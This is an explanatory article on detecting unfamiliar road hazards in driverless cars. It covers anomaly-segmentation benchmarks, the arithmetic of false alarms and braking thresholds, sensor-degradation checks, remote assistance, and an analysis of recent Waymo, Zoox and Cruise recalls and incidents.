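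*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a well-known vision-language model, without further training. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its use of language raised average precision by 6.4 points over an earlier method on one road-anomaly test. Such gains are useful, but naming an object doesn't establish whether it is dangerous. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, point out that a traffic cone that is harmless at the roadside is hazardous in the lane, and argue that vision-language models have no explicit way to judge whether an object belongs where it is.

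Occupancy prediction estimates whether each small block of space is filled without identifying the object, so the calculation is the same for a sofa as for a horse. Suppose the odds that a certain block above the road is filled are 1 to 1,000, and a lidar return from the block is 20 times as likely if it is filled as if it is empty. After three scans with a return, the odds that it is filled are 20³ to 1,000, or 8 to 1, provided the errors in the scans are independent.

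Occupancy alone would not have been enough in Tempe. The label "other, standing still" already meant that something of unknown type filled a space, but the software did not account for its movement. An occupancy system therefore also has to estimate how the filled space is moving.

Detecting whether space is occupied, without identifying the object, is probably the best general protection against unfamiliar solid objects, but it can't distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block. Research systems commonly divide space into blocks 0.4 m high, and debris 0.2 m high fills only half of one. Wet concrete fills no space above the road. A trained network can also make the same mistakes about occupancy as about object classes. Li and colleagues show a lidar model that labelled an armchair on the road as road surface, even though its shape was in the data.

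### What the benchmarks measure

In most tests, a program must mark every pixel or lidar point that belongs to an anomaly. The usual score is average precision (AP), calculated over pixels or points instead of whole objects. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that the program wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the anomalous ones.

The early tests were small. *Lost and Found*, from 2016, contains images of objects that researchers had placed on five streets, and Fishyscapes reused 275 of them for testing. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, contains 100 pictures of anomalies from the web and 382 of obstacles staged on nine streets. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), introduced the first large lidar test, with 8,022 scans. The table compares older and recent AP scores, most of which Mu and colleagues collected.

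| Test | Older result | Best recent result |
|---|---|---|
| **SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies** | 49.1 (2022) | 96.6 (2026) |
| **SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles** | 5.0 (2022) | 95.3 |
| **Fishyscapes, *Lost and Found* images** | 36.6 (2021) | 93.6 (2026) |
| **STU, lidar** | About 6 or less (2025) | 61.3 (2026) |

No single method achieved all of these results. PixOOD leads the Fishyscapes test but scores only 68.9 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies. *LARAD* leads on those anomalies but reaches only 77.8 on Fishyscapes. Mu and colleagues trained it on more than 6,000 images in which they moved familiar objects onto the road, because they found that earlier detectors reacted mainly to unusual textures. They attribute its weaker Fishyscapes score to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

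The camera tests generally score only the road area. When de Martino and colleagues scored whole *Lost and Found* images instead, the AP of their best version fell from 87.46 to 0.20, and its FPR95 rose from 1.81 to 70.49 per cent. The extra false alarms came from areas away from the road. The whole-image figures are too pessimistic, because a planner can ignore most alarms on buildings and in the sky. It still has to consider alarms on the verge, because a loose horse would first appear there.

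Even an excellent obstacle-detection score leaves many errors. The best FPR95 that Mu and colleagues list for obstacles is 0.05 per cent. If the road fills 500,000 pixels, that means an average of 250 road pixels per image are wrongly flagged as obstacles, about as many as a small piece of debris would cover.

Speed also matters. De Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD from about 4 to 75 frames a second on an NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots, partly by moving one step of the calculation to the graphics processor. They measured this speed with images 640 pixels wide, but the AP of 87.46 with images 2,048 pixels wide. An object in the smaller image has about a tenth as many pixels. In their railway tests, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels cut one version's AP from 56.75 to 10.60.

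The most impressive improvement is in lidar. On STU's separate validation set, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an AP of 6.94 for an ensemble of networks and 0.17 for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble wrongly flagged 37 per cent of normal points at the 95 per cent threshold. Nekrasov and colleagues explain that the standard methods often labelled anomalies as known objects with high confidence. Li and colleagues reached an AP of 61.3 on the test set by training on artificial anomalies, made by raising irregular patches of the road surface in ordinary scans. They also corrected for classes such as "road" having far more points than others.

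STU is still easier than motorway driving. Of its 70 sequences with anomalies, 68 were staged with objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, and the recording car drove at no more than 50 km/h. STU scores only objects within 50 m that have more than five lidar points, but a car travelling faster than about 78 km/h cannot stop within 50 m. It also leaves out objects such as parking meters and utility boxes, so false alarms on these don't count against a detector.

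### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Tests like these contain many anomalies, but real driving contains very few. Suppose that one frame in a million holds a true anomaly, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of such frames and 0.1 per cent of all others. A billion frames then contain 1,000 with an anomaly, of which the detector flags 990. It also flags about a million ordinary frames, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for each true one. In general, if *π* is the share of anomalous frames, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

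*rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

Here, about 0.1 per cent of alarms are true. Perfect recall would barely raise that share. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Braking hard for every alarm would be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a harmless shadow, with another car 30 m behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide, because avoiding a collision would take a gap of 45 m. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by less than 4 m.

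Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode from September 2016 to March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records don't give the causes, so they don't show whether needless braking was to blame.

A car should brake hard if the probability that an obstacle is real, multiplied by the harm of hitting it, exceeds the probability of a false alarm multiplied by the harm of braking for nothing. If hitting the obstacle is 100 times as harmful as braking for nothing, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so a single alarm with a 0.1 per cent chance of being real isn't enough. But if easing off does only a 5,000th of the harm of a collision, the threshold for easing off is 0.02 per cent, and the car should slow gently while it collects more evidence. Uber's one-second delay protected against false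 alarms, but the software could have braked gently during that second.

A tracker that waits for several detections in a row also filters out some false alarms. It is less effective when false alarms, like misses, persist from one frame to the next, as they tend to do. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent at ten frames a second, five in a row would occur about once in three million years if false alarms were independent. If each instead had an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the following frame, with the same overall rate, a run of at least five would occur about every 20 minutes. This is 12 times less often than a false alarm in a single frame, but still far too often for hard braking.

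A tracker can help distinguish real debris from a reflection by checking whether the object behaves like a solid one. As the car approaches, real debris grows in the image at a predictable rate and stays in the same place on the road, while a reflection often moves with the car. A return from a second kind of sensor also helps. None of this works if the tracker discards the object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did.

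### Sensors that fail without appearing to

All these methods depend on the sensors still registering what is there. A broken cable is easy to detect because the data stops, but a camera with a wet lens keeps supplying images at the normal rate. The software finds few objects in them, as it would on an empty road. An unfamiliarity score may not rise, because a grey, featureless image can resemble an ordinary overcast scene. In Lee's closed-track tests, the lidar detector's confidence did not indicate that fog had shortened its range.

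Degradation detection therefore has to compare what the sensors register with something they ought to register. The software can do this in several ways:

- **Fixed marks:** If one patch of the image stays the same while the car moves and everything else shifts, there is probably dirt on the lens. A smear 2 degrees wide hides about 1 m at a distance of 30 m, enough to cover a pedestrian.
- **Known landmarks:** Suppose a map shows 20 poles within 100 m, and the lidar normally detects each with a probability of 95 per cent. If it finds only 8, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation.
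- **First detections:** If the tracker usually picks up oncoming cars at 150 m but the last five appeared at 60 m, visibility has probably fallen.
- **Other sensors:** If radar keeps finding vehicles that the cameras miss, the cameras may be impaired.

Each check has its own gaps. A check for unchanging images can give a false result under a clear sky, which also stays the same from frame to frame. A check that relies on detecting oncoming cars or poles has little to detect on an empty country road, and one that compares two sensors can fail when rain weakens both. A sensitive check raises false alarms in clear weather, which leads drivers to ignore it, while an insensitive one warns too late, as NHTSA alleges of Tesla's FSD.

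The most useful output is a detection distance rather than "working" or "failed", because the planner can turn it directly into a speed limit. For example, if the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle only within 40 m, the car has to slow to about 69 km/h.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is usually the best first response to an unfamiliar object, since it gives the software more time and makes any collision less severe. It is also appropriate when the system is unsure whether it has detected an anomaly. The car may then drive around the object, which can mean breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line. Bogdoll trained a driving program with a reward that permits such exceptions when the situation calls for them. This approach handles anomalies that the system has already detected, so it depends on the detection methods above.

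If the car can't continue, it has to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition. An Arizona order from 2018, which NTSB quotes in its report, describes this as a "reasonably safe state" and gives a complete stop as an example. But a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, in a smoke-filled tunnel or in front of a fire station.

Stopping in a motorway lane because of a single alarm can be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose the alarm has a 0.1 per cent chance of being true, 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, and one driver in 10,000 fails to react to a stationary car. During a ten-minute stop, about 167 vehicles approach, and the chance that one of them hits the stopped car is about 1.7 per cent. With these invented numbers, it would be better to continue slowly to the hard shoulder or the next exit. That requires working sensors, so a car with badly impaired cameras needs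 another way of finding a safe place to stop.

A driverless car can also call a remote assistant for help. Koopman lists four conditions for this to be safe. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the situation, including earlier events, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign. The assistant must also have enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, the company must train and monitor assistants to keep their mistakes rare, because the car can't correct them. For example, if the software can't identify the colour of a traffic light and the assistant reports green when it is red, the car will drive through it.

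Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. In 20 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 278 m. Remote help is therefore useful for a car that is stopped or barely moving, such as one in front of a closed road, but it can't prevent a collision with debris 100 m ahead.

False alarms also determine how many assistants a company needs. If 1,000 cars each request help every two hours and each request takes a minute, about 8 assistants are busy on average. If the cars requested help at every false alarm in the tracking example, one every 20 minutes, about 50 would be busy. An event that triggers requests from many cars at once can overwhelm a team of either size.

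### Whether reasoning models can interpret new scenes

A model that can reason about a scene might do some of the assistant's work within the car, such as working out that a man holding a stop sign on a pole is directing traffic, even if no driving dataset contained that combination. The best evidence comes from Wagner and colleagues, who tested models on rare situations. Three general-purpose models not specially trained for driving, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 3.57 and 4.18 out of 10, while the two standard end-to-end driving models scored 3.29 and 3.52. Knowledge from outside driving therefore seems to help when driving data is scarce.

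These scores are still low, and AutoVLA, a driving model that reasons, scored only 3.13. Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affects their driving. Corrupting the reasoning until it made no sense changed the planned paths only slightly, and removing it made some models worse and others better. The advantage of reasoning models may therefore come largely from their size or training data. However, when a model's reasoning and path disagreed, the reasoning was usually right, which suggests that the models often interpret a scene better than they drive through it.

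Koopman is more sceptical. He argues that machine learning has no common sense and is "uneven at best at faking common sense", and he expects robotaxis to need remote assistants for a long time. Wagner and colleagues' results don't refute this, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably encountered roadworks, accidents and most of the other scenarios in their study in some form. Scenes that are new to the model could be much harder.

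A more modest use of a slower reasoning model would be to check alarms from a fast detector. Suppose the detector raises 1,000 false alarms for each true one, and the reasoning model rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones. If the two make independent errors, about 11 false alarms remain for each true one, and the probability that an alarm is true rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. That is well above the 1 per cent threshold for hard braking in the earlier example. The car could ease off during the check, which might take a few tenths of a second. But the reasoning model would examine only what the detector had flagged, so it would miss a strip of tyre that the detector took for bare road.

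## What driverless fleets have missed in service

Many perception failures leave no record, but some failures of driverless cars become public because a company that recalls vehicles in the United States must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events behind it and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the cars drive. All the cars run much the same software, so the number recalled reflects the size of the fleet, not the number that failed.

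The table applies the four kinds of perception failure from the mattress example to the main cases.

| Failure | Vehicles recalled | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Cruise: dragged pedestrian (2023)** | 950 | Registered but not recognised |
| **Waymo: gates and chains (May 2025)** | 1,212 | No verdict |
| **Waymo: stopped school buses (December 2025)** | 3,067 | Recognised but misjudged |
| **Waymo: flooded roads (May 2026)** | 3,791 | Recognised, but the car responded wrongly |
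| **Waymo: freeway construction zones (July 2026)** | 3,871 | Some not recognised, others unclear |
| **Zoox: heavy smoke (July 2026)** | 105 | No verdict |
| **Waymo: closed freeway lanes (November 2026)** | 4,488 | Probably not recognised |
| **Waymo: officers directing traffic (November 2026)** | 4,488 | Recognised, then misjudged |

No company has reported that its sensors failed to register the hazard in any of these cases. This is encouraging for cars that combine several kinds of sensor, but the evidence is weak because the filings hardly mention sensor readings. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank or marked it "not reported" in all five of their filings in the table from May 2025 to July 2026.

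### Detected, then mishandled

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. The car had detected the possible danger in time, so the fault lay mainly in its response. It may also have misjudged the depth, since cameras, lidar and radar register little below the surface of muddy water. The same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

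NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus failure to a software update that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this failure before. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The car had detected the bus but misjudged what the bus was about to do. In ISO's terms, a change to one part of the software had turned a scenario the cars could handle into an unknown hazardous one.

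Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month after a media report of a car passing a bus. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, the cars had received 12 citations but had not hit anyone.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This is the kind of human mistake that Koopman warns the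 car cannot correct. But the car needed the assistant only because its software could not tell with enough confidence that the signals were active, even on a clear, dry day.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had installed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is a good sign, but a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

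The recall over officers directing traffic followed a collision in May 2026. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based partly on the filing, reports that the car recognised and obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the road directly ahead was clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. The software had not continued to apply the stop instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software failed in a similar way in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

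### Closed freeways

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that closed a lane.

Waymo says that in the second group, the Bay Area cases, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Any of these cases could therefore involve a failure of recognition or a bad decision, while the Phoenix cases count as not recognised. A detector can find every cone and still miss the closure, because the gaps between cones are wide enough for a car and only the row as a whole marks the lane as closed.

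In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo restricted its cars on 6 November to keep them out of such lanes, according to Tiền Phong. In another incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide.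 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but had no permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

### Gates and smoke

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 known collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. That wording covers almost every failure after the sensor itself. A chain across a driveway is as difficult for sensors to detect as the rope in the earlier table, so the cars may have registered some chains too late or not at all. Gates are much larger, and the software may have detected them but treated them as passable.

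Waymo could separate these cases by checking its logs to see whether the software correctly listed the gate among the objects it passed to the planner. Waymo had identified the problem itself and was already working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The release that made such collisions much less likely reached the whole fleet by 26 December.

The Zoox recall involved a single event, which The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places in Las Vegas. On 20 June 2026, an empty vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid firefighters at work on a street. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. The firefighters put out cones to block two of the three lanes only after a remote worker had guided the vehicle into reverse.

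Smoke can be an object to avoid, and it also shortens the range of cameras and lidar. Zoox states that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which suggests that it did not recognise the smoke. But the hard braking suggests that the vehicle registered something inside the smoke, too late to stop smoothly. Zoox has not published what the cameras, lidar and radar picked up, or when. It reported the event to NHTSA five days later, as its exemption from certain vehicle standards required, and released a software update on 15 July. Zoox found no similar event in its records, but that search could easily miss vehicles that drove through thinner smoke without braking.

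### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had one of the most serious failures of a driverless car to date. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that a side camera had shown the woman's legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so this was a failure of recognition. It also misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a side impact, but here it caused further injuries.

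Cruise recalled 950 cars after one dragged a pedestrian, and changed the software to keep a car stationary after such a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### A child behind a stopped car

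A Waymo probably detected a child too late in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, though none of the recalls is a clear case of late detection. The car hit the child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had come out from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², as in earlier examples, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 8.0 m, and stopping completely takes 8.6 m. The car would therefore have avoided the child if it had detected the child from about 60 cm farther away or been travelling at 15 mph. These figures are only a guide, because real brakes and reaction times differ, but they explain why NHTSA is interested in whether the car was driving cautiously enough. Better sensors could not have detected the child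 through the vehicle, but the planner could have allowed for someone behind it.

### One fault in hundreds of cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled. Dark traffic lights are not very rare, and Waymo had planned for them. The company said a few days later that its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

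A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one in ten, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars send 20 requests a minute at first, but 12 assistants can answer only 12, so a queue forms. After an hour, about 280 cars are waiting, even though waiting cars send no new requests. The last in line will wait about 23 minutes, whereas a car that asked for help on an ordinary day would hold up traffic for one minute.

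Koopman, quoted by Yoshida, calls this a "common cause failure". Human drivers react differently to a dark junction, whereas cars with the same software tend to fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 2 per cent chance of stalling in a power cut. If the failures are independent, a power cut stalls about 20 cars, and rarely more than 30. If a shared condition causes them, 49 power cuts might stall no cars and the fiftieth might stall all 1,000. Perception coverage is an average, so it is the same in both cases, although only a stall of all 1,000 cars at once can block a city.

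Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, states without citing a source that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Koopman also wants a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal could expose a shortage of assistants, which tests of a single car cannot.

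The construction-zone events also had a shared cause, since seven cars entered closed lanes in one area on one day. They are much less informative about the variety of road hazards than seven unrelated failures would be.

### Safer on average

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than a list of its failures suggests. Its cars have driven about 220 million miles without a driver, by Electrek's count. A 2026 study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that they had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to an opinion article on the urban transport site Streetsblog. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* puts the institute's figure at roughly 65 per cent. The two articles may be quoting different measures, but both figures show a large reduction and come from outside the company. Waymo itself reports 94 or 95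 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but those figures are less independent and based on fewer crashes.

Even the Austin school bus incident supports the comparison in one way, because the driverless vehicle was one of six that passed the stopped bus, and people were driving the other five.

These results apply only to Waymo. Engadget notes that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin. Zoox's 105 vehicles would take a long time to cover enough miles for a precise estimate.

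Crash counts also leave out most of the failures described above. A car that passes a school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks a fire engine adds to the count only if it hits something. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

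False alarms can also injure people without a crash. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report, based on US workplace-safety data, that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered dozens of injuries in one year, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. Braking was the most common cause, and the cars often braked for debris that was not there.

A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still regularly mishandle unfamiliar situations. Suppose 4,500 cars each drive 150 miles a day and mishandle an unfamiliar situation once per million miles. The fleet would have about five such events a week. At the same rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have about one every 83 years.

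If one in 20 of these surprises ends in a crash, they add 0.05 crashes per million miles. Suppose human drivers have 3 police-reportable crashes per million miles. A fleet with 68 per cent fewer would have 0.96, and preventing every crash caused by a surprise would lower this only to 0.91. Most of the fleet's advantage comes from avoiding common human errors, such as inattention and drunk driving, so its average crash rate can keep improving while the surprises continue.

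### A shrinking tail or a moving one

On an optimistic reading, the recalls show the repair process working. Waymo finds a kind of failure, then fixes it or excludes it from the operating domain. Few of the known events injured anyone. The fleet also grew quickly, with the number of vehicles recalled rising from 1,212 to 4,488 in 18 months. If mileage rose in proportion, Waymo would have had 85 per cent more surprises even if it had halved their rate per mile. Waymo also began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, so some new kinds of failure were to be expected. Recalls may also have become more frequent because regulators pay closer attention, and because a company that can update its whole fleet remotely loses little by filing one.

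On the other reading, the set of rare situations changes over time. Waymo's own update created the school bus defect, and cars still entered closed lanes in October after the construction-zone fix in June. Koopman argues that more cars, miles and cities inevitably bring more exposure to edge cases, and that collecting data and fixing problems as they appear may have been enough only in the early stages. Aviation, he writes, did not become safe by waiting for planes to crash. He thinks reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

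The freeway events give some support to this second reading. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the software fix, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. The comparison is rough because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods and restricted freeway driving during both. The first list also leaves out some "other events", and the two recalls may define a closed lane differently. Still, if the fix had largely solved the problem, there should have been a much clearer drop in events, unless freeway mileage had grown several times over.

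But neither reading fits the heavy-tail argument very well, because most of these situations are ordinary. Any developer would expect school buses, gates, cones and officers directing traffic. Flooding and smoke are rarer but still foreseeable. The unforeseen element was usually a combination of circumstances, such as an officer hidden by traffic, or an interaction between two parts of the software. More examples of school buses might not have prevented a fault in predicting what the bus would do next.

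The recalls provide little evidence about new kinds of failure. The table's six Waymo recalls and the later school bus review make seven cases. Gates, floods and officers appear once each, and school buses and closed freeways twice. From the three kinds that appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 3/7, or 43 per cent, of future cases will be of a new kind, with a standard error of about 38 percentage points. Recalls are also not a random sample of failures, because a failure can lead to a recall only if someone notices it. A better measure would be the number of surprises per million miles, including harmless ones and counted separately for streets and freeways, together with the share that repeat a known kind. Waymo and Zoox do not appear to publish either figure.
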